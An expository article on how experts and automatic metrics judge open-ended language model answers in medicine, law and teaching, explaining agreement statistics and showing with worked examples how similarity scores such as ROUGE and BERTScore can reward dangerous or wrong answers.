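# Evaluating Open-Ended Language Model Answers in Medicine, Law and Teaching

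## What makes a professional answer good, and how agreement with experts is measured

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and then write text. Patients, tenants, lawyers and students ask them questions and get several paragraphs in reply. Judging how good these answers are is hard in medicine, law and teaching, because quite different answers to the same question can be right, and a small mistake in an otherwise excellent answer can hurt somebody.

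How an answer can be marked depends largely on the form of the question. A closed question comes with a fixed list of possible answers, such as "Which of these most raises the risk of bleeding in someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin: paracetamol, ibuprofen or codeine?" The one right option is ibuprofen, and a computer can mark the answer against a key. An actual patient is more likely to write "I take warfarin and I've hurt my back, what can I take?" A doctor could defend more than one answer to that. One good answer recommends paracetamol, gives a daily limit and warns against ibuprofen. Another starts by asking how the injury happened, since a fall matters more in someone who bleeds easily.

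Legal questions divide the same way. "Can a spoken agreement ever be a binding contract?" is closed, and the answer is yes. "My landlord has kept my whole deposit because of a stain on the carpet, what can I do?" is open-ended. One lawyer would argue that the stain is ordinary wear. Another would argue instead that the landlord missed a legal deadline, if the local statute sets one. In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) reserves the term "open-text" for answers of this sort, in which the writer applies the law to a set of facts in prose and no answer key could list every version that deserves credit.

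Evaluators have a few standard tools for marking such answers. A reference answer, usually written by an expert, is what they compare the model's answer with. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* that medical researchers often call it a "gold standard". A similarity score automatically measures how closely an answer resembles the reference, by shared words (BLEU, ROUGE) or by numerical representations of meaning (BERTScore). A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, for what an answer should contain or avoid. For example, an answer might gain points for warning against ibuprofen and lose points for recommending more than the daily maximum. A model grader is a language model that scores another model's answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge.

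These tools overlap. For *LexRubric*, a set of Chinese legal questions (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legal experts first wrote a reference answer and then used it as a guide to write a rubric, so a model can earn full marks with an answer that looks nothing like the expert's.

### Three kinds of good answer

A medical answer is clinically sound if it is accurate, complete enough to act on, suited to the patient and safe. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies and grouped the qualities that human raters look for. These include accuracy, currency (whether the answer reflects present knowledge), comprehensiveness, reasoning, the risk of harm, and usefulness, by which they mean advice that users can apply to their own problems.

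A doctor who sees only the question and the answer can judge much of this. The claim about ibuprofen is true or false regardless of who asked. The doctor may also notice what is missing, because Croxford and colleagues count as an omission any important fact or decision that a medical professional would have included. An omission that could do harm, such as a missing test or warning, is an error of omission.

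The rest depends on the patient. Paracetamol is sensible advice for most people on warfarin but needs more thought for someone with liver disease. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, distinguish "What is MRI?", which a model can answer without knowing the patient, from whether an MRI is appropriate for the person in a given record. Sometimes even the record doesn't help. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026), skin cancer patients practised dressing a wound while a researcher-controlled voice assistant answered their questions. One question was "Is this the tape?" The written procedure explains when to use tape, but not what the patient is holding. Refusing to answer would be little use either, so a good reply would have to ask what the patient sees or explain how to tell the tape from the other supplies.

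A legal answer is defensible if its conclusion follows from real, current and applicable authority (statutes, regulations, decided cases) by reasoning that a competent opponent could not easily defeat. The conclusion may differ from the one in the reference answer. The term in German examination law is *vertretbar* (defensible). Nagl explains that an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a thin argument may still earn fewer points than a strong one.

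A law professor can tell just by reading an answer whether the writer spotted the issues, stated a rule, applied it to the facts and reached the conclusion without a gap in reasoning. The law faculty who marked answers for *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) judged much the same things, along with clarity of writing. But reading the answer isn't enough to check its citations, because a citation can look perfect and refer to a source that doesn't exist. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that do legal research, therefore treats sources as part of correctness. Its attorneys specify which authorities an answer must cite, and a single invalid link makes the whole answer wrong.

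A legal answer must also fit the jurisdiction. A statute can be real, in force and accurately quoted but still not help a tenant because it applies in another state. In LexRubric, experts wrote shared standards for questions with missing context and for answers that depend on the jurisdiction. A lawyer grading an answer without knowing where the tenant lives can check only whether it includes a request for the location, or at least a warning that the law varies.

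A teaching answer is pedagogically useful if it helps the learner understand the task and later do it alone. A correct answer can still be the wrong reply. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who says that 5 times 6 is 50. "It's 30" would be accurate and complete, but the tutor in the example instead remarks that 50 is 5 times 10 and invites another try. Kochmar and colleagues judge such replies on four criteria that a teacher can rate from the dialogue: whether the tutor recognises the mistake, points to where it lies, offers guidance without giving the answer away, and makes the next step clear.

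Whether the reply helps depends on the student. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, argue that feedback can be pedagogically sound and still fail because students ignore it or cannot apply it. They therefore compared students' code in a programming course before and after feedback, to see whether a given sentence of the feedback had led to a change and whether the change was correct. This comparison only partly accounts for the student, because it doesn't show whether someone who fixed one program with a hint could fix the next without one.

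### Measuring agreement

In a metric validation study, experts rate a set of answers, and researchers score the same answers with an automatic metric and measure how well the scores match the ratings. Several statistics can measure this match, and they can give very different impressions of the same data.

One way to measure agreement with experts is to compare how an expert and an automatic score rank the same answers. Suppose a physician ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the score ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six possible pairs, the score puts five in the same order as the physician and reverses one, B and C. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks instead of raw scores, and here it is 0.8. Both are rank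 correlations and run from −1 for an exactly reversed order to 1 for an identical one, with 0 for no relation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, which here is five of six, or 83 per cent, compared with an average of 50 per cent for random guessing.

Ties complicate measuring agreement, because experts often find several answers equally good. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) illustrate this with six items that human raters scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which is correct except that the last two are swapped. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which ranks the four items that the raters scored equally. A common version of Kendall's tau is almost the same for both metrics, at 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a correctly predicted tie as a success, which gives the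 first metric a pairwise accuracy of 14 out of 15 pairs and the second 9 out of 15.

The usual statistic for judgements that fall into categories, such as safe or unsafe, is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, so that 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. One calls 6 abnormal and the other 9, and they agree on 17 of the 20, or 85 per cent. Two people assigning labels at random at those same rates would agree on 52 per cent on average (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

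Kappa can look alarmingly low even when percentage agreement is high if one category is rare, as Ye and colleagues warn, and dangerous answers probably are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 5 answers in 100 as dangerous, but only one answer is flagged by both. They agree on 92 answers, yet kappa is about 0.16, because nearly all the agreement is on answers that neither reviewer flagged. If the purpose is to catch dangerous answers, kappa is more informative than the percentage. For ordered grades, weighted kappa counts a small difference between grades as less disagreement than a large one. Related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha handle more than two raters.

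The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical marks. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, that is the share of the variance in marks that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters and noise. Its two main versions measure consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose one professor gives three essays 10, 12 and 14 points and a stricter colleague gives them 7, 9 and 11. The consistency version ignores the constant three-point gap and equals 1. The absolute-agreement version counts the gap. The essays contribute a variance of 4 and the difference in strictness adds 4.5, so the result is 4/8.5, or 0.47. With a pass mark of 10, the lenient professor passes all three students and the strict one fails two, yet the Spearman and Kendall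 correlations would both be 1. Nagl makes the same point about automatic graders. Their correlation with the correct grades can be 1 even if every grade is three points too high, which doesn't affect a ranking but can change who passes.

An ICC may also describe either a single rater or the average of a panel. Panel averages are more stable, so it is unfair to compare a model grader's agreement with a panel to one human's agreement with another. All these statistics treat the experts' judgement as the standard, so two raters who overlook the same drug interaction still agree perfectly.

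### Single answers and whole models

Researchers measure agreement at two levels. Answer-level agreement is how closely a score's ranking of individual answers matches the experts' ranking. System-level agreement is the same comparison for whole models, ranked by their average scores. In the table below, three invented models answer four questions. Each cell gives an expert's mark out of 10, followed by an automatic score out of 100.

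| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 9 / 88 | 7 / 60 | 4 / 20 |
| Question 2 | 8 / 50 | 6 / 53 | 5 / 57 |
| Question 3 | 9 / 48 | 6 / 52 | 3 / 55 |
| Question 4 | 8 / 54 | 7 / 55 | 4 / 60 |
| Average | 8.5 / 60 | 6.5 / 55 | 4 / 48 |

The expert's average marks and the average scores both rank the models A, then B, then C, so the system-level Kendall correlation is 1. On individual questions, the score matches the expert's ranking only for Question 1. It reverses the ranking for each of the other three, so 9 of the 12 within-question pairs are wrong. The usual way to measure answer-level agreement is to correlate the two sets of marks within each question and then average the correlations. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives this method as a formula. Here the average is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4, or −0.5.

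The ranking is correct only because of one large, correct difference on Question 1. Real scores may behave similarly. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) suggests that a metric may be competent only at penalising bad output and unable to tell average from good. Averaging over many questions can also produce a correct ranking from an unreliable score. If a score favours the better of two models' answers on just 55 questions in 100, and its errors are independent, then over a thousand questions it will almost always favour the better model on most of them, though it is still wrong on 45 in 100. That may be good enough for someone choosing which model to license, but not for a clinic that wants to hold back unsafe replies before patients read them, because the clinic has to decide about each reply.

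A study can also overstate agreement by pooling all the answers into one correlation, regardless of which question they belong to. For example, experts might rate three answers to an easy question 9, 8 and 7, while the scores being tested are 80, 85 and 90. For a hard question, the experts' ratings might be 3, 2 and 1, and the scores 20, 25 and 30. The scores reverse the experts' order within each question, yet the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.92, because every answer to the easy question is rated and scored higher than every answer to the hard one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes this pattern in model graders, where strong overall agreement comes from what the answers to a prompt have in common, while the ranking among those answers is weak.

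The terms vary between papers. Deutsch and colleagues, who work on machine translation, use "segment-level" for single answers, while *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) uses "verdict-level" for a model grader's individual decisions. The number of models also matters. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random score will rank them correctly one time in six.

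## How similarity scores are computed and why they can reward a dangerous answer

A similarity score is computed from only the answer and the reference, so it doesn't take into account the patient's record or the text of the statute. This works if the reference is correct and a good answer must roughly resemble it. Both conditions often fail in medicine, law and teaching.

### Counting shared words

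The best-known similarity scores come from translation and summarization, where staying close to a human text was a reasonable goal. Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 to compare machine translation systems, and Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to compare automatic summaries. Both count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. "Do not give" contains three 1-grams (the single words), two 2-grams ("do not" and "not give") and one 3-gram.

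Precision is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the answer. BLEU uses precision. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, explain that each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once, so an answer that repeats "paracetamol" ten times gets credit for one. The usual formula is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

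where p₁ to p₄ are the precisions for runs of one to four words. BP is a brevity penalty, because otherwise a very short answer could get perfect precision by saying almost nothing. It equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference. For shorter answers it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the answer. Evaluators usually add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, since a single answer often shares no four-word run with its reference, and one zero makes the whole product zero.

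ROUGE began as a measure of recall, which suits summaries because a summary can easily leave something out. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation for Health Documents* (2025) gives that original version, the number of matching n-grams divided by the number in the reference. Many medical studies instead report F1, which combines precision P and recall R. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) defines it for single words as

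ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R)

ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of words. ROUGE-L replaces the number of matches with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. These scores are still in use. *MedErrBench* (2026), a test of finding and correcting medical errors in three languages, reports all three versions of ROUGE as well as BLEU and BERTScore.

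### A dangerous answer with a perfect score

Suppose a parent asks what to give a child with a fever. In children, aspirin can cause Reye syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver, so the reference answer is "Do not give aspirin to the child; use paracetamol." One model answers "Give aspirin to the child; do not use paracetamol." Another answers "Avoid salicylates in under-16s because of Reye syndrome; acetaminophen is the safer choice." Salicylates include aspirin, and acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol, so the second answer gives the right advice and explains why.

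The reference and the dangerous answer contain the same nine words, so precision and recall are both 9/9 and ROUGE-1 is 1.00, the highest possible score. Each text has eight pairs of neighbouring words, and six match: "do not", "give aspirin", "aspirin to", "to the", "the child" and "use paracetamol". This gives a ROUGE-2 of 6/8, or 0.75. The longest common subsequence is the seven words "give aspirin to the child use paracetamol", so ROUGE-L is 7/9, or 0.78. For BLEU, three of the seven three-word runs and two of the six four-word runs match, which gives (1 × 6/8 × 3/7 × 2/6)^(1/4), or 0.57.

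The sound answer has 14 words, counting "under-16s" as two, and shares only the word "the" with the reference. Precision is 1/14 and recall is 1/9, so ROUGE-1 is about 0.09. The answer and the reference share no pair of consecutive words.

| | Dangerous answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| BLEU | 0.57 | 0 |

Few real answers will be perfect rearrangements of the reference, but moving one sentence within a longer document can also change the meaning without lowering the score. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) tests scores for clinical notes by planting errors in the notes. One planted error moves a sentence from the assessment and plan into the patient's history, where a drug that the doctor intends to prescribe can read like one the patient already takes. ROUGE-1 did not fall in a note where this was the only change,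 though it fell by 0.08 when text was deleted at random.

### What BERTScore repairs

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to recognise different wordings of the same thing. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", though the second is much closer in meaning.

BERTScore uses a language model, originally one called BERT, to turn each word or piece of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers that also depends on the surrounding words. Words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and is 1 if the directions are identical. For a reference with words x₁, x₂ and so on, and an answer with words y₁, y₂ and so on, the formulas are

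R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

where |x| and |y| are the numbers of words. In other words, each word in the reference is paired with the most similar word in the answer, and R is the average of those similarities. P does the same in the other direction. "Imported" can now match "foreign", and "acetaminophen" can match "paracetamol", so the sound answer about aspirin should no longer score close to zero.

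Raw BERTScores tend to be high and close together, even for poor matches. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting a baseline b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and dividing by 1 − b. This changed one English-to-German translation system's score from 0.87 to 0.66. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how the answers rank.

### What BERTScore may miss

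BERTScore can still give the dangerous aspirin answer a high score. Each word in the answer has an exact match in the reference, so the score would be 1 if the vectors ignored context. Only the effect of "not" on the vectors of the words around it can lower the score, and that effect is often small. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which BERT filled in a missing word the same way whether or not the sentence contained "not". It also reviews several studies in which metrics built on BERT gave high scores to sentences that meant the opposite of the reference.

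Training can make a metric more sensitive to negation. Anschütz and colleagues trained a version of BLEURT, a related metric that learns from human ratings, on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, many of them negated. On a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, a changed negation lowered the new metric's score by 0.93 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.15 for a standard version of BLEURT. A changed number lowered it by only 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the standard version, so the training did little to make the metric more sensitive to numbers.

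Similarity scores show the same weakness on medical text. Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, altered reference reports on spine scans and measured how much BERTScore fell. Reversing a negation ("no disc herniation is present") lowered the score by 6.6 per cent, exactly as much as replacing words with synonyms. Naming the wrong level of the spine lowered it by 5.3 per cent, while superficial changes to the structure, such as a standard header, lowered it by 11.5 per cent. *Beyond Fluency* also counts swapping "stenosis" for "narrowing" as a serious error, which is harder to accept because the two words mean nearly the same thing. The results for negation and location don't depend on that classification.

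An answer with the wrong dose can still score well because different numbers have similar vectors. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) gives an example in which changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" slightly raised BERTScore. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested metrics on chest X-ray reports with errors that clinicians had checked, such as a 3 cm mass changed to 8 cm. Reports with serious errors of size or distance still had an average BERTScore of 99 out of 100.

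The metrics that Li and colleagues tested often scored serious errors above harmless rewordings. BLEU averaged 78 for the serious errors and 42 for the harmless changes, ROUGE-L 88 and 66, and BERTScore 97 and 93. The test design exaggerates part of this gap, because the reports with serious errors kept most of their surrounding text, while many of the harmless examples were cut down to the altered phrase. But real errors also tend to appear within long stretches of correct text, and a score of 99 for a report with the wrong tumour size is a problem even without the comparison.

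A vague answer can also score as similar to a precise one. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) contrasts "medication" with "acetaminophen 500 mg every 6 hours", which is related in meaning but also specifies the drug and dose. Conversely, a correct answer can score low because it uses different units from the reference. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations by their similarity to the reference, and one that gave a man's height as 1.80 metres instead of 5 ft 11 in came 551st by BERTScore but 124th by human ratings. A correct dose in grams might also score low if the reference gives it in milligrams.

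Similarity scores can also penalize a wrong name too lightly. One translation in the same set said "English" where the reference said "German language". Human raters ranked it 558th out of 560, but BERTScore ranked it 131st. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) explains that even opposites such as "happiness" and "anger" get similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. Aspirin and paracetamol also occur in similar contexts, such as sentences about fever, pain, tablets and doses.

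Newer metrics are better at this but not reliable. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) kept each translation fixed and replaced names in its reference with wrong ones, which should lower the score. XCOMET and MetricX, two of the strongest metrics trained on human ratings, gave a higher score in 27 and 23 per cent of cases respectively, and BERTScore did so in 95 per cent. The BERTScore figure is so high that the wrong names alone may not explain it. A language model wrote the altered references, and Kim and colleagues warn that its style may have left traces in them.

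### The wrong gene

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) reports a case in which a wrong answer outscored a correct one. The question was about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a condition in which benign tumours grow on the bones. According to the reference answer, the genes are EXT1 and EXT2. GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, named both. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small Google model with extra medical training, named a different gene, GNAS. Someone who relied on that answer could order a test for the wrong gene and be falsely reassured by a negative result.

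MedGemma's answers nevertheless shared slightly more words with the reference. Their word-level F1, which is essentially ROUGE-1, was 0.27, against 0.25 for GPT-4.1-nano, and their ROUGE-L was 0.16, against 0.15. Buskila attributes this to shared generic phrasing. An answer about a genetic disease can match "mutations", "gene", "inherited" and "condition" without naming the right gene. A model grader that compared the answers with the reference gave MedGemma an average of 0.00 and GPT-4.1-nano 0.92.

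The differences in word overlap are tiny, and Buskila picked the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But a useful metric would have given the two answers very different scores. The averages over 50 questions also cast doubt on these metrics. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored higher than GPT-4.1-nano on ROUGE-L (0.172 to 0.165), while the model grader scored GPT-4.1-nano higher (0.73 to 0.57). BERTScore barely distinguished the five models, which all scored between 0.84 and 0.85.

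### Five ways to fail

These examples involve several problems that need different remedies. One is that a question can have several valid answers. BERTScore helps if the answers differ only in wording, but they often differ in content, like the two arguments about the tenant's carpet stain. If the reference answer contains one argument, a list of synonyms won't make the other match it.

Similarity scores also give minor and serious errors the same weight. Deleting "the" from the aspirin reference gives "Do not give aspirin to child; use paracetamol." Deleting "not" instead gives "Do give aspirin to the child; use paracetamol." Both versions have a ROUGE-1 of 0.94, a ROUGE-2 of 0.80 and a ROUGE-L of 0.94. BLEU even scores the dangerous version higher, at 0.77 against 0.61, because losing "not" near the start of the sentence breaks up fewer long runs of words. BERTScore has an option to give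 rare words more weight, which may help with the names of drugs and genes. It probably won't help with "not", which is one of the most common words in English. Weighing errors by the harm they could do requires a judgement that none of these formulas includes.

Omissions are a third problem. Suppose the reference is "Take ibuprofen with food three times a day for the back pain, but not if you take warfarin." A model gives the first twelve words and leaves out the warning. The answer's precision is perfect, its recall is 12/18, and its ROUGE-1 score is 0.80. BLEU's brevity penalty lowers its score to 0.61, but that penalty depends only on length, so adding six words of harmless padding would remove the penalty. *SafeLLM* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions from clinical guidelines, notes that longer answers tend to do better on measures of recall, and that overlap scores are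 poor at showing whether missing or added information is a safety risk. If the expert who wrote the reference also forgot the warning, an answer is not penalized for omitting it and loses precision for including it.

The reference itself may be wrong, too narrow or out of date. If it was written when the advice was to avoid aspirin only under the age of 12, an answer that correctly gives the current limit of 16 will not match it on that point. One of Buskila's reference answers was too narrow. The question was whether alprazolam, a drug for anxiety, can lower blood pressure, and the reference reported only that it worked as well as a blood pressure drug in emergency patients with very high readings. A model grader gave 0.04 to a model that cautioned that alprazolam is not a usual treatment for high blood pressure, and 0.83 to one that simply said yes. Similarity scores have the same problem,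 as does any method that treats such a reference as the truth.

Bad references become more of a problem as models improve. Kim and colleagues looked at large translation evaluations from 2022 to 2024, in which human raters had marked errors in both the reference translations and the machine ones. Depending on the languages, between 19 and 87 per cent of the reference segments contained at least one error. The human reference usually ranked first in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 a machine translation ranked above it in all three language pairs. The paper on *Medmarks*, a collection of 30 medical tests, mentions that some new models can correct poor reference answers (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026). A similarity score would count those corrections as mistakes.

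Finally, an answer can score well when its conclusion is right but its reasoning is wrong. If the reference is "Do not give aspirin to the child, because it can cause Reye syndrome" and the answer ends with "tooth decay" instead, 11 of the 13 words match and ROUGE-1 is 0.85. The advice is right, but a parent who believes the reason may decide that one tablet won't hurt. Croxford and colleagues point out more generally that automatic metrics often don't measure whether a text follows clinical logic. Sound reasoning matters just as much in law, where it is a large part of what the client pays for.

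### The case for similarity scores

Some evaluators no longer use similarity scores for open-ended answers. Warner and colleagues use model graders instead, because word-overlap scores often fail to recognize different wordings of the same meaning, and BERTScore lacks a modern model's knowledge of the world. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 studies of medical imaging models. Four reported BLEU or ROUGE and one reported BERTScore, though several of the models did not write reports.

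There are still good reasons to use similarity scores, most obviously speed. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 16 seconds with BERTScore and in 5 seconds with BLEU, on a single graphics card of the time. No panel of physicians can read 3,000 answers every time a developer changes a model. The scores are also repeatable if everyone uses the same software and settings, whereas Buskila's model grader gave somewhat different marks when it graded the same answer again.

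Similarity scores can also be good at comparing whole systems, at least in the field they were made for. In a 2018 evaluation of 16 systems that translated German into English, average BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings, and average BERTScores had a correlation of 0.999. For individual sentences, the Kendall correlations were only 0.42 and 0.55. Moderately bad references don't necessarily change system rankings much. Kim and colleagues damaged references in seven ways, and for five of them, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed places. Wrong names reversed up to 8 pairs. How well these results carry over to medical answers depends on how closely the scores follow physicians' ratings.

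Similarity scores make most sense when good answers can't differ much from one another. Croxford and colleagues consider them adequate for simple extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the source. In *MEDEC* (2024), models have to find an error in a clinical note and correct the sentence that contains it. *MEDEC* scores the corrections with ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, which had agreed well with human judgement of clinical text in earlier work. A correction is short and should leave most of the sentence unchanged, so a large difference from the reference is a warning sign. Shortness alone doesn't make the scores reliable, though, as the nine-word aspirin answer shows. Someone still has to check separately for the changes that matter most, such as a different drug or dose, or an added or missing "not".

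More references help with some of the failures. Suppose a second expert adds "Avoid aspirin in under-16s because of Reye syndrome; paracetamol is safer." Ten of this reference's 12 words appear in the sound answer, whose ROUGE-1 rises from 0.09 to 0.77. Zhang and colleagues compare an answer with each reference and keep the highest score, so extra references can never lower a score. The dangerous answer keeps its 1.00 because it still matches the first reference perfectly.

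Comparing an answer with several expert-written references and keeping the highest score does much to solve the problem of several valid answers, if the experts think of enough of them. A correct answer can also score well when one reference is wrong, but an answer that repeats that reference's mistake still gets full marks. Averaging the scores would reduce the effect of the mistake, but it would also penalise a good answer for not resembling all the other references. Neither method gives "not" more weight than "the", and neither checks the reasoning. An answer that omits a warning can still score well by matching a reference that also omits it.

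## Similarity scores compared with physicians' ratings

The aspirin example shows that a dangerous answer can get a high similarity score. Studies that compare similarity scores with doctors' ratings give a better idea of how often the scores are wrong in practice. Most of them find that the scores agree only weakly with doctors' ratings of single answers, though they can be reasonably good at ranking whole systems.

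### Single answers

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compares a dozen automatic measures with 16,041 expert judgments of medical answers in English and Chinese. Some of the English questions come from patients with skin conditions or wounds, who also supplied photographs. Each of these questions has at least two reference answers by medical professionals, and many of the skin questions have more than four. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers to be rated. Two practising dermatologists rated the skin answers, and two doctors specialising in general surgery and emergency medicine rated the wound answers. They gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for overall quality, and could disagree with the references. The remaining English questions, from a set called LiveQA, are health questions that people sent to the US National Institutes of Health. Their answers and ratings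 come from a 2017 competition.

In each cell below, the first number is the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with the overall ratings, and the second is pairwise accuracy.

| | Skin | Wounds | LiveQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 / 0.46 | 0.10 / 0.39 | 0.13 / 0.25 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 / 0.49 | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.16 / 0.25 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 / 0.57 | 0.22 / 0.45 | 0.41 / 0.29 |
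| Prometheus (small open grader) | 0.14 / 0.55 | 0.20 / 0.59 | 0.26 / 0.61 |
| GPT-4o as grader | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.59 | 0.39 / 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as grader | 0.41 / 0.62 | 0.37 / 0.64 | 0.43 / 0.64 |

ROUGE scores barely correlate with the physicians' ratings. BERTScore does better. Averaging it over all the references, instead of using the best match as here, makes little difference and gives correlations from 0.20 to 0.40. The large model graders do better still, but their correlations are also modest. GPT-4o and Gemini graded some of their own answers, but this doesn't seem to explain their lead, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote none of the answers and did about as well. The references seem to matter more, since without them the correlations for GPT-4o and Gemini on skin and wounds fell to between 0.14 and 0.24, roughly level with BERTScore on wounds and well below it on skin.

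In the LiveQA column, BERTScore's correlation is almost as high as Gemini's, but its pairwise accuracy is 0.29, below the 0.33 expected from random guessing between "better", "worse" and "equal". Ties probably explain the low accuracy. Yim and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the metric and the expert agreed on a win, a loss or a tie. The graders could give only a few different marks, so they often gave two answers the same mark, as experts do. BERTScore can take almost any value, and although the study treated scores less than 0.05 apart as tied, this rule seems to have produced very few ties.

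For the writing style of Chinese answers about wounds, similarity scores matched the rater on only 1 to 2 per cent of pairs and the graders matched on 49 to 62 per cent, although none of them correlated much with the ratings. This can only happen if the rater gave nearly every pair equal marks and the similarity scores almost never did. If experts rate 60 of 100 pairs as equal, a score that never produces a tie can get at most 40 pairs right, however well it orders them, while one that calls every pair a tie gets 60. Prometheus probably benefits from the same effect on LiveQA, where its accuracy is 0.61 but its correlation is only 0.26. The comparison would be fairer if two answers counted as tied whenever their scores differed by less than a margin fitted to each score's own scale.

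Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer gap between graders' ratings and similarity scores in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*. They asked seven language models 25 common questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of rare disorders of the lymphatic system. Three specialists rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote each one. GPT-4's answers had the highest average rating, 4.77, so the researchers used them as references and tested the automatic scores on the other 150.

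The Spearman correlation with the physicians' average rating was 0.24 for METEOR (a word-overlap score that also matches different forms of a word), 0.33 for ROUGE-L, 0.36 for BLEU and 0.41 for BERTScore. It was 0.76 for GPT-4 when it graded with the reference answers in view. Those references were GPT-4's own answers, which may have helped, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o still reached between 0.66 and 0.70 without a reference. The physicians agreed closely with one another (intraclass correlation 0.85), so inconsistent ratings do not explain the similarity scores' weak correlations.

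### What the experts rate

How well a score correlates with experts' ratings also depends on which quality the experts are rating. In the pilot study *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) had six models each summarise 30 patient records for radiologists about to read an abdominal scan. Clinicians wrote the reference summaries. Panels of four experts then rated the 180 model summaries on six criteria, five of them on a scale from 1 to 5. For the sixth, hallucinations (invented or false statements), they recorded only whether there were any.

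BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the ratings for relevance and 0.53 with those for completeness, which is higher than in most of the other studies. For hallucinations, its correlation was 0.23, and those of the other similarity scores were between 0.10 and 0.19. The hallucination rating was yes or no, which limits the correlation. About three in ten summaries contained a hallucination, and at that rate even a score that separated them perfectly from the rest would reach only about 0.8, which is still far above 0.23.

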